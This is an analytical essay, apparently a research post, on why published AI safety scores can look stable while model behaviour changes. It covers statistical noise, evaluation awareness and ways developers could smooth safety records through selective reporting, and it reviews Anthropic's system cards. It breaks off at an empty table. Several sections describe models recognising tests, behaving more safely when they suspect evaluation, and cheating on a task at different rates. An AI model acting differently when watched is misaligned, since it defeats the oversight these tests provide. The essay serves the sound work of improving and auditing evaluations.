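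The washing machine manufacturer can't keep its extra reserve for ever, because repair bills eventually show that the estimate was too high, and its profits have to match the cash it generated over its whole life. Safety scores don't reverse like this, so a developer can choose the same favourable system prompt for every release. An investigator also can't look for a reversal, as Gerakos and colleagues did with earnings.

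An auditor can also compare a company's profit with its bank statements. The nearest equivalent for a safety metric is a record of what the model did after release, but that record depends on how many people use the model, what they ask for and which failures someone notices. If reported misuse doubles, the model may be less safe, or it may just have twice as many users.

Public companies must report on fixed dates and under common standards, even after a bad quarter. AI developers choose when to release a model and largely choose which tests to publish, so a developer with a bad test result can delay the model, retrain it and publish only the later score. Safety tests may be meant to prompt exactly this kind of delay and retraining, so a missing bad result is much harder to interpret than a missing small loss in company earnings.

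Common standards also give accounting researchers large samples of roughly comparable figures. The quarterly study used about 830,000 of them, while the review of system cards by Campsie and colleagues covered 22 documents, many of which reported different tests. A statistical gap like the one at zero would be almost impossible to establish with so few documents.

Finally, the SEC had rules to enforce. It could charge Fulton because the bank had departed from its own published valuation method, and Interface because its adjustments broke accounting standards. A developer that changes its grader shortly before a release usually breaks no comparable rule, unless it has committed in advance to a particular method.

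## The variation that a stable safety score can hide

When a developer calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built, according to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). That score can change when the model hasn't, and it can stay the same while the model's behaviour changes a lot. A violation rate depends on:

1. which prompts the tester happened to choose
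2. randomness in how the model generates each response
3. the wording of each prompt
4. the grader, which may be a person or another model
5. the test software and settings, such as the system prompt
6. differences between the test and ordinary use, including whether the model can tell them apart

A margin of error normally covers only the choice of prompts and the randomness of the responses. A score can therefore be steady and have a small margin even when there is a lot of uncertainty about how the model behaves in use.

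### How far chance can move a score

Suppose a model gives harmful responses to a share *p* of a test's *n* independent prompts. The standard error, roughly how far the measured rate typically falls from the model's true rate on such prompts, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 prompts and a harmful response rate of 1%, it is about 0.31 percentage points. About 95% of results fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so a model with a true rate of 1% could easily score anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%.

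If the next model scores 1.4% on another 1,000 prompts, the standard error of that score is about 0.37 points. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared errors, or 0.49 points. The rise of 0.4 points is smaller than this, so it is within noise, but it isn't evidence of stability either. The true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 1.4 points, and a rise of 1.4 points would more than double the violation rate. Each test would need about 6,000 prompts for a difference of 0.4 points to reach two standard errors.

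These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out standard statistical methods for testing language models, including a correction for prompts that come in groups:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*)

Here *sᵢ* and *sⱼ* are the results on two different prompts from the same group, *s̄* is the average result, and the sum counts every such pair in both orders. If the model tends to pass or fail whole groups, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows.

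Miller applied the correction to Anthropic models. On a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled. A safety test with translated prompts has the same problem. If 1,000 prompts are 100 requests in ten languages, and the model responds the same way to every translation, the standard error at a 1% violation rate is about 1 percentage point instead of 0.31.

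### Comparing models prompt by prompt

Developers can compare two models more precisely by giving them the same prompts and subtracting the results prompt by prompt. The standard error then depends on how often the two results differ. Suppose the old model fails on 10 of 1,000 prompts and the new one fails on 14. If the 14 include the old model's 10 failures, the models differ on only four prompts and the standard error of the difference is 0.20 percentage points. If the failures don't overlap, the models differ on 24 prompts and the standard error is 0.49 points, as in the unpaired comparison.

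In the first case, the rise of 0.4 points is two standard errors, but four prompts are too few for the formula to be reliable. Four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight, so even this result could easily be due to chance.

Pairing can also reveal changes that cancel out in the average. If each model fails on 10 prompts, their scores are identical whether they failed on the same 10 or on two sets of 10 with no overlap. Miller recommends publishing the correlation between the two models' results alongside the difference in their scores. Here the correlation would be 1 if the failures were the same and about zero if none overlapped.

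Current practice follows this advice only partly. Anthropic published a margin of error with Fable 5.1's harmless response rate. In the summary of its Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic says that a small drop in election integrity was within the margin of error. It also calls the single-turn harmless response rate "slightly lower", but doesn't say in the summary whether that drop was within the margin. Readers can't make a paired comparison from two averages, because it requires the results for each prompt.

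### Two models with the same failure rate

Suppose model A has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt at any prompt, while model B always fails on 1% of prompts and never fails on the rest. Both have a violation rate of 1%. After 100 independent attempts at each prompt, A will have failed at least once on about 63% of prompts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), but B on only 1%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
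| Average violation rate | 1% | 1% |
| Standard error with 1,000 prompts | 0.31 points | 0.31 points |
| Typical variation when rerunning the same prompts | 0.31 points | 0 |
| Standard error after averaging ten runs | 0.10 points | 0.31 points |
| Prompts failed at least once in 100 attempts | 63% | 1% |

Miller splits the variance of a score into one part that comes from differences between prompts and another that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. Running each prompt *K* times divides only the second part by *K*. All of A's variance is of this second kind, so repeated runs help. B's estimate would improve only with more prompts, but a tester who gets exactly the same score ten times might wrongly conclude that it is already very precise.

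The outcome consistency measure from Rabanser and colleagues barely separates the two models, giving A 0.96 and B 1.

Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful queries without trying to bypass their safeguards. They first took a single response to each query, with the model always choosing the most likely next word. They then sampled 10,000 responses to each query with the usual randomness and counted the queries that produced at least one harmful response.

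| Model | Queries with a harmful response, single response | After 10,000 responses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

On the single-response test, Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B differed by two queries, which is well within noise. After 10,000 responses, they were 47 points apart. By then, Llama would have failed on practically every query if it had behaved like model A, with the same 1.6% risk on each, and would still have been at 1.6% if it had behaved like model B.

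Counts like these require a very accurate grader. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless responses would make a perfectly safe model appear to fail on 63% of queries. Olmo's result suggests that the grader's error rate was lower than this, at least for that model, but some of the apparent failures may still be grading errors.

Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. So model B may be less safe than it looks from repeated attempts. A user who gets a refusal can rephrase the request and might find one of the prompts that always work. For the same reason, a developer that rewords its test between releases can't assume the old and new scores are comparable.

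### Refusals that change between runs

*The Instability of Safety* tested how consistently four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters refuse harmful requests. Each model received 876 requests 20 times each, once for every combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (starting points for the random number generator). Another model labeled each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got responses with different labels.

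| Model | Requests that changed label at temperature 0 | At temperature 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |

A model at temperature 0 always chooses the most likely next word, so its responses to the same request should be identical. But Llama gave exactly the same text in all five runs for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 for only 17.6%. Small differences in how graphics processors do arithmetic are a likely cause. The grader also gave different labels to the same text for nine of the 154 requests on which Qwen 2.5 gave identical responses.

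Measured instability depends partly on how it is counted. With a different grader, Llama changed its answer on 32% of requests, compared with 27.3% originally. Treating partial help as a refusal reduced the average share across the four models from 24.9% to 11.4%. Instability was concentrated in debatable cases. Of the 112 requests involving copyright, 89.3% were unstable by the study's threshold, compared with none of the 15 involving self-harm. These are small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

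A model's refusal rate can stay nearly the same between runs even when many of its individual answers change. Suppose a model always refuses 800 of 1,000 requests and has a 50% chance of refusing each of the other 200. About 100 requests will get a different answer on the second run, but the refusal rate will typically change by only about one percentage point because most of the changes cancel out.

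Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers vary less, but Miller advises against it as a way to reduce noise, because it changes the model's behaviour and can bias the score. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of helping with each harmful request at its normal temperature. At temperature 0, it may refuse every time and score a violation rate of 0%. A later release with a 40% chance could also score 0%, because refusal would still be more likely. Users at the normal temperature would see four times as many violations, with no change in the published score.

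A grader can hide changes in a similar way. Suppose it catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. If a model's true violation rate doubled from 1% to 2%, its score would rise by less than half, from about 1.9% to about 2.8%.

### Forecasting failures too rare for a test

A test of 1,000 prompts with no failures is compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million similar conversations, so it is a poor guide to tail risk. Two releases can both record no failures even if one fails a hundred times as often as the other.

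In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method for predicting such failures from a small test. They estimated each query's elicitation probability *p*, the chance that a single response shows the unwanted behaviour, rather than recording only whether the query produced a failure. They found that −log *p* for the riskiest query tends to fall as a power of the number of queries.

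For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million (1 in 10^6) chance of producing a harmful response, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (1 in 10^4) chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have about a one-in-460 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 about a one-in-60 chance. A tester could make this forecast without seeing a harmful response if they had another way to estimate the first two probabilities.

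In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues did this by calculating the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful answer. They used queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and versions of both that had not been trained to be assistants. They based each forecast on the ten riskiest queries in a small sample.

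Forecasts of the highest misuse risk among 90,000 queries, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

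A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a forecast with that margin is more informative than a score of zero. The forecasts are sensitive to which queries are in the small sample, since only ten queries determine the result. They also assume that people will ask the same kinds of questions after release as testers asked before it, so they don't cover new ways of asking.

### Models that recognise a test

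Larger samples can't correct for differences between the test and ordinary use. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) compares safety tests to laboratory experiments, whose results may hold only under the conditions tested. For instance, a model that can find errors deliberately added to a laboratory protocol may not be able to help someone whose experiment has failed.

Safety tests can also understate how safely a model behaves in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how six models acting as agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use.

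Evaluation awareness may explain part of this gap, but a model's guess about the purpose of a test may matter more than whether it recognises that it is being tested. When Hsu and Arnesen told the agents that they were being evaluated, the agents' results did not change significantly. Telling them what the test was measuring had a large effect, and a correct description moved the results in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often stated the wrong objective.

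A model's ability to recognise tests can also keep its safety score steady. Suppose a model recognises 90% of test prompts and responds harmfully to 1% of those. It treats the other 10% like ordinary requests, where its violation rate is 4%, so it scores 1.3% on the test. If the next release violates at a rate of 8% in ordinary use but recognises 95% of test prompts, with the same 1% rate on those, it scores 1.35%. The developer has reported both results accurately and done nothing to make them similar, but the published scores don't show that the violation rate in ordinary use has doubled.

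Models can learn to recognize evaluations even when developers don't train them to. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports that evaluation awareness rose during a short training run even though researchers had removed the training examples that showed it.

Anthropic has tried to measure how often awareness affects its models' choices. In the company's automated audits, an investigator uses tools that give evidence of a model's internal activity, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means that this evidence connects the model's awareness to something it chose to do. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites the share of transcripts with such scores:

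| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or higher |
|---|---:|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, either in direction or in size. This is a serious gap. If the model acted more safely in those transcripts than it otherwise would have, the audit makes it look too safe. If it was confused about the test's purpose, the audit could make it look worse than it is. cheema also found the prevalence figures hard to interpret because of confusing wording and incomplete disclosure.

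One small outside test did measure a change in behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The sentence cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2's improvement over Fable 5.1 therefore appeared to be 23 percentage points without the sentence and 46 with it. The result is relevant to Mythos 5.2 because, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are again versions of one underlying model.

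peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and the comparison uses one environment and the wording that had seemed most revealing in earlier tests. It also doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding, because the added sentence told the models something about what the benchmark measured.

Other evidence is mixed. OpenAI says that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, citing work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its own o3. When researchers suppressed the internal signs of awareness in Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behaviour increased, but a similar intervention had little effect on another model. *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* covers about 32,000 runs of six models and found that test-like wording predicted changes in refusals more reliably than signs of awareness in the models' written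 reasoning did. The study was correlational, so the wording may not have caused the changes, but it suggests that counting how often a model mentions a test is a poor way to estimate the effect.

Testers can avoid some of these problems by using real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that takes de-identified conversations from a recent deployment and replays them with a new model to estimate how often it will misbehave after release. The new model should have less reason to suspect a test, because the prompts came from ordinary users. But those users were talking to an earlier model, and a more capable one may attract requests that nobody thought worth making before. Monitoring after release would cover those requests too, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-release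 testing indicates several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

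## How a developer can smooth a record without reporting a false number

A safety score can stay steady by accident while a model's behaviour changes, but a developer can also make it steadier on purpose, using only real measurements. Between training a model and publishing its system card, the developer decides which version to release, which test run to report, which tests to keep, and which earlier model to use for comparison. It also decides what settings and software to use, how finely to rate the results, when to release, and whether to train on material that resembles the tests. All of these decisions can be made for legitimate reasons, and many leave no public record.

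### Reporting the closest of ten results

Suppose a developer wants its next model's refusal rate to match the previous model's, and its test results vary around that target by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. A single result misses the target by 0.80 points on average. If the developer runs the test ten times and reports the closest result, the average miss is only about 0.12 points.

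The chance that one result misses by more than *x* is 2(1 − Φ(*x*)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The closest of ten misses by more than *x* only if all ten do, so its average miss is

∫₀^∞ [2(1 − Φ(*x*))]¹⁰ d*x* ≈ 0.115

The reported scatter falls about sevenfold, but the model is no more predictable than before, because the developer has only chosen among measurement errors.

| What the developer reports | Average error | Average distance from target | Standard deviation of reported scores |
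|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A single result | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| The closest of ten | 0 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| The best of ten | +1.54 | 1.54 | 0.59 |

Choosing the best of ten results inflates the reported scores by about a point and a half. It also makes them vary less than single results would, so a developer that only wants high scores will smooth its record somewhat as a side effect.

Selection can hide much of a real change too. Suppose the violation rate doubles from 1% to 2%, and the developer runs a test ten times with 1,000 fresh prompts each time. If the developer reports only the run closest to 1%, the reported rate will average about 1.35%, which shows about a third of the rise. The average of all ten runs would be close to 2%.

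Developers sometimes have good reason to discard a run, such as a grader failing halfway through. The discarded runs remain in the company's logs, but outsiders can't tell they exist unless the system card gives the number of runs.

Choosing between versions of a model is more defensible, because the versions really differ. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers commonly finish training with several candidates that are good at different tasks, and have to pick one. If half of the variance in the candidates' scores comes from real differences and half from measurement error, releasing the closest of ten still cuts the reported scatter about sevenfold. The scatter in the released models' true refusal rates also falls, but only by about 28%.

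Ten candidates from the same training effort also offer less choice than ten independent results, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculated that picking the best of 27 related variants calls for the same statistical correction as picking the best of 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike the variants are. If ten candidates were equivalent to only five independent ones, the closest would miss the target by about 0.21 points, which would still be nearly a fourfold reduction in scatter.

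### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public leaderboard that rates models by having users vote for the better of two anonymous responses. Singh and colleagues analyzed about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in a single month before it released Llama 4 in 2025, or 43 including those on the separate vision leaderboard. Google had 10 private variants over three months. Developers could see how their variants did and publish only the one they preferred.

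In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the expected best rating by about 50 points, although a summary box in the paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants. In their small experiment on the real leaderboard, two identical copies of one model received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

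LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the 100-point figure came from an arbitrarily chosen variance, and put the boost at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new users vote. It also said that any developer could test privately, under a policy public since March 2024. Much of the disagreement is probably about how much the variants really differ, since private testing is meant to find a better model rather than a lucky score.

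LMArena also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. The overlap is a good reason not to think one copy was better, but the complaint about selection still stands, because a developer that can choose between two noisy ratings benefits from the noise.

The operator said Meta should have made it clearer that its public entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The operator then added the downloadable version of Llama 4 as a separate entry.

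Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still allows developers to test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw models. But a developer that offers early access to a model through Arena must confirm in writing that it intends to release that model. If a developer releases a model that it tested before release, the rating stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released version. These new votes gradually reduce the effect of luck on a rating that was selected for being high. A score in a system card isn't corrected in this way unless somebody runs the test again.

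This evidence concerns inflated scores on a leaderboard that measures what users like rather than how safely models behave. Nobody has shown that Meta or any other developer chose a variant because its rating was close to an earlier one. The episode shows only that such a choice is possible, since a developer with 27 private results could pick the one closest to its last score as easily as the highest.

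Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated strategic submission in a market with six developers in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. In one version, developers could pay to submit up to ten entries each round and benefit from the best one. The gap between published scores and what users received grew slightly in both paired runs where language models made the decisions, by 0.011 and 0.008 in the simulation's units. Developers who paid also got early access to new benchmarks, so selecting the best entry may not have been the only cause. Two runs can suggest the direction of the effect but are too few to estimate its size.

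A more relevant assumption for smoothing is that every score published in the simulation is the developer's highest so far on that benchmark. If a developer's measured scores were 70, 78, 74 and 80, the public would see 70, 78, 78 and 80, which hides the decline. Dave and colleagues chose this rule to represent how companies report results, so it isn't evidence that companies report this way.

### Which tests stay in the record

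A developer can drop a test on which the new model did unusually badly or well, and readers will see less change in the remaining results. Developers already replace capability tests often. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing models in 2025. It found 231 benchmarks across 139 releases. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in only one release, so readers couldn't use the announcements to track a model family's results on that 38.5%.

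The study covers press releases and company blogs but not system cards, and developers may be more consistent in documents written for specialists. It also covers only one year, so some benchmarks that appeared once may have returned in 2026. The study is good evidence that developers have a wide choice of tests to highlight, but none of its benchmarks addresses safety, so it provides no evidence on whether developers use that choice to smooth safety metrics.

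Developers also change how they describe a test. LiveCodeBench measures programming ability, but only 53.7% of the release announcements presented it as a coding test. xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". If a developer moved a safety test with a bad result from "harmful requests" to "adversarial robustness", the result would not affect the average for harmful requests, even if the developer published every score.

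Sometimes one small test causes most of the movement in an average. Yang and Chen studied five closely related models on two equally weighted tests. The mathematics test supplied under 9% of the questions but about 91% of the average's sampling variance, because a score based on fewer questions is noisier. Dropping that test would make the average look steadier.

There are also good reasons to change a test, but a developer could hide a decline by comparing a new model's score on the repaired test with an old model's score on the faulty one. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests how well AI agents work at a computer's command line. Repairing them barely changed the ranking of the agents but raised scores by up to 12 points, which could hide a decline of several points. The maintainers have since adjusted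 time and computing limits and removed tasks that had become too easy.

A version number makes such a change visible, and rerunning the older models makes it harmless. When Arena changed how it measures one kind of agent reliability, it explained the new method in its *Leaderboard Changelog*, said that many models had shifted and promised recalculated scores. An undisclosed cut to the questions is much harder to notice. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) uses the term "silent subsetting" for reporting results on part of a benchmark as if they covered all of it. If a report omits the number of questions, a reader can't tell that some are missing.

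### Settings and test software

When a model is tested as an agent, software called a harness gives it tools, instructions, a memory and rules for retrying after a failure. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives several examples of how much the test setup affects performance. GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the important parts available. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the larger budget.

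A developer could make a more capable model look like its predecessor by testing it with a smaller token budget. Suppose the old model completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks with 100 million tokens, while the new one completes 60% with the same budget but only 42% with 10 million. If the developer reports 42%, a large rise in a dangerous capability looks like almost no change. The score is still a correct measurement, whether or not the developer states the budget used.

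Rules about which results count can matter as much. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After METR removed successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Removing those successes was right, but a developer that removed them for one release and not the next would create or hide a twofold change.

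*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists other choices that experimenters can make after seeing early results, including how to combine runs and whether to retry or exclude those in which the model gives no answer. Suppose one release commits 12 violations in 300 test tasks, a rate of 4%. The next also commits 12, but 90 of its 300 runs crash. Its rate is 5.7% if the developer excludes the crashed runs, but stays at 4% if the developer counts them as safe.

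Evaluators often need new test software, since a harness built for an older model may limit what a newer one can do. In its guidance, OpenAI asks evaluators to report the model's settings, tools, harness, budget and number of attempts, along with any changes to these. It praises METR for reporting that it had switched to new test software and retested models on it. The guidance doesn't settle how the choice of harness affects tests of misalignment, where giving a model more freedom might also change how it misbehaves.

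Developers' published results rarely include enough detail for readers to check any of this. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers 180 combinations of model and benchmark for which both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported a result. The outside evaluators filled in an average of 16.6% of the basic fields needed to reproduce a result, and the developers filled in 0.0%. Without those details, a reader usually can't distinguish a change in the model from a change in the setup.

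### The comparison model, the rating scale and the date

A system card usually compares a new model's score with an earlier model's. For example, a new flagship model with a violation rate of 2.4% would look much worse beside the last flagship, at 1.0%, but ordinary beside the flagship before that, at 2.2%, or the company's last small model, at 2.6%.

The last flagship isn't always the right comparison, because a new model may replace a cheaper product. OpenAI recommends fixing the tasks, scoring and budget for a controlled comparison. This keeps the conditions the same, but the developer can still choose a convenient model to compare against, and there may be several. On another public leaderboard, Yang and Chen found that 391 of 394 gaps between neighbouring models were too small to show which was better, even before allowing for selection. A developer can therefore often find a model and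 truthfully report that its new one performs similarly. Readers can spot that a less convenient model was left out if the developer has already published that model's score on the same test.

Ratings such as "low" and "medium" hide changes within each band. If "low" means a violation rate below 3%, releases with rates of 0.4%, 2.9% and 1.1% all get the same rating, although the second rate is about seven times the first. Readers can't see that difference unless the developer also publishes the rates. Review boards do need simple ratings to make decisions, and a precise figure can suggest more certainty than a test provides. Coarse ratings also don't always make a record look steadier, because they can exaggerate a small change, such as a rise from 2.9% to 3.1% that moves a release from "low" to "medium".

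Developers can also reduce apparent change by choosing what to release and when. If a refusal rate is going to fall from 98% to 92%, a developer can spread the fall over three releases, each two points below the last. Smaller updates are easier to test and reverse, so there can be good reasons to release this way. The developer can instead withhold a version with an unusual score, as it might for good safety reasons. Readers can detect the gradual decline by comparing the newest model with the oldest, but they can't check a withheld version because it has no public score.

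### Training close to the test

Developers can also change the model until it gets the expected score. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data while keeping the total amount of training the same. Increasing the share of data from Chatbot Arena from zero to 70% raised the models' win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test with similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought only limited benefits on other tasks.

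LMArena replied that the experiment is weak evidence about Chatbot Arena itself, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and a language model judges the answers. The reply is reasonable, but the fixed questions and automatic judging make the experiment more relevant to safety metrics, since many safety tests use both.

A developer would smooth a record this way by training only until the score returned to its usual level. Suppose the last model failed on 1% of a safety test and on 1% of similar requests from ordinary users. An early version of the next model fails on 4% of both. The developer adds training examples close to the test prompts, and failures fall to 1% on the test but only to 3% on ordinary requests. The published rate is still 1%, but users see failures three times as often as they did with the last model.

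Fixing failures that tests reveal is one of the main purposes of testing, and the improvement may carry over to other requests. The published score can't show whether it did. To check, someone has to write new prompts of the same kind and run them. Worse results on those prompts than on the familiar test are a sign that the improvement didn't fully carry over.

### Smoothing without intending to

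Ordinary product work could lead to almost all of these choices. A team may pick a candidate because customers prefer it, repair a faulty benchmark, upgrade its test software, compare a model with the product it replaces, or delay a release to fix a problem. A rule that no model may ship with a refusal rate below 95% would by itself make the published record steadier, because the team would keep retraining weak candidates until they passed. If the rule worked as intended, many scores would be just above 95%.

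Reporting one of several valid runs because of its score, or choosing a comparison model after seeing which one makes the result look normal, is harder to explain as product work. Even then, the people involved may believe they are correcting errors. An engineer who expects a refusal rate of about 95% and gets 91% will naturally suspect a fault and rerun the test, but will accept a result of 95.2% without rerunning it.

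Suppose results again scatter by chance around the expected score with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the engineer repeats each release's test until a result lands within 1 point of that score, then records only that result. The average recorded distance from the expected score falls from 0.80 to 0.46 points, a drop of more than 40%, although the engineer runs fewer than 1.5 tests per release on average. Each repeat looks like a sensible precaution, but the record becomes steadier because the engineer only looks for mistakes in surprising results.

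## What successive system cards show

Anthropic's main score for harmful requests has changed a lot between releases, whereas a developer smoothing its safety metrics would publish scores that barely changed. The violation rate rose 24-fold in ten months, from 0.22% for Claude Opus 4.5 in its November 2025 system card to 0.36% for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 2.16% for Mythos Preview in April, and 5.33% for Fable 5.1 in September.

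Anthropic made the test harder over this period, so the models didn't become 24 times worse. But a developer trying to make its safety record look steady probably wouldn't have published those four numbers.

OpenAI warns in its GPT-6 Astra card that scores from its earlier cards are generally not comparable. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of 28 cards from nine developers, includes only two from Google, and they cover different product lines. Most of the usable evidence therefore concerns Anthropic, and other developers may not behave the same way.

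### The same models in different cards

Anthropic usually reruns some older models on the current version of its test, so the same model can have different scores in different cards. These are the violation rates, in percent, for single harmful requests. The September figures are for models without a system prompt.

| Model | Nov 2025 card | Feb 2026 card | Apr 2026 card | Sept 2026 card |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
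| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.13 | 2.05 | | |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.69 | 1.30 | | |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.22 | 0.31 | | |
| Opus 4.6 | | 0.36 | 0.73 | |
| Mythos Preview | | | 2.16 | |
| Mythos 5 | | | | 2.91 |
| Opus 5 | | | | 3.66 |
| Fable 5.1 | | | | 5.33 |

The rate for Opus 4.6 doubled between February and April because the test changed. In April, Anthropic added prompts about illegal drugs, split one category in two and merged two others. It had already added Hindi and a set of prompts about explosives in February. All four models that appear twice look worse in the restated results.

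Only figures from the same card are comparable. Opus 4.6 was about as safe as Opus 4.5, since they differed by 0.05 points and had margins of error of 0.05 and 0.04. Mythos Preview was clearly worse than Opus 4.6, and Fable 5.1 was clearly worse than Mythos 5. None of the models in the April column appears in the September one, so linking the two columns requires the cards in between.

The drug prompts explain most of the rise in April. Mythos Preview responded inappropriately to more than 25% of them, compared with less than 5% for Opus 4.6. If drugs were one of 16 equally weighted categories, they would account for at least 1.6 percentage points of Mythos Preview's 2.16% overall rate.

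Anthropic could have waited to add this category until its models did better. The February and April cards also report results on a second set of harmful requests, which Anthropic designed to be harder but which contains no drug prompts. Scores varied less on this set. Opus 4.5 gave harmless responses to 99.28% of the requests, Opus 4.6 to 99.18% (99.19% in April) and Mythos Preview to 99.14%. Anthropic published both sets of results, although publishing only the second would have hidden the decline on the first without reporting any false numbers.

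### A comparison that changed direction

Anthropic also reports over-refusals, or refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. In November 2025, it reported a rate of 0.23% for Opus 4.5. The February card reports 0.68% for Opus 4.6 and restates the Opus 4.5 figure as 0.83%, which makes the new model slightly better than the old one on this measure. A reader who compared the new model's rate with the original 0.23% might conclude that over-refusals had tripled.

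This reversal might make a reader suspicious. Anthropic attributes the changes in older models' figures to the new prompts and languages, and its breakdown by language allows a partial check. For the six languages in both cards, the average rate for Opus 4.5 rose from 0.24% to 0.72%, so Hindi accounts for only about 0.11 points of the increase. The explosives prompts may account for much of the rest, because Anthropic noticed that Opus 4.6 was more cautious about them than about other subjects. But the published tables don't show why the English rate rose only from 0.17% to 0.22% while the Arabic rate rose from 0.32% to 1.35%.

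The method was sound, since Anthropic ran both models on the same new test. However, the system card does not break down the results by category and language together, or give the new model's score on the old test.

Over-refusals and violations have also tended to move in opposite directions. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, violations rose from 0.73% to 2.16% while over-refusals fell from 0.71% to 0.06%. Between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, violations rose from 3.66% to 5.33% while over-refusals fell from 0.09% to zero. These look like real changes in how readily the models answer sensitive questions, and the cards report both rates.

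### Restatements and dropped tests

Anthropic disclosed these changes in its 2026 cards.

| Test and card | What changed | Margin of error given | Older models' scores | What Anthropic dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
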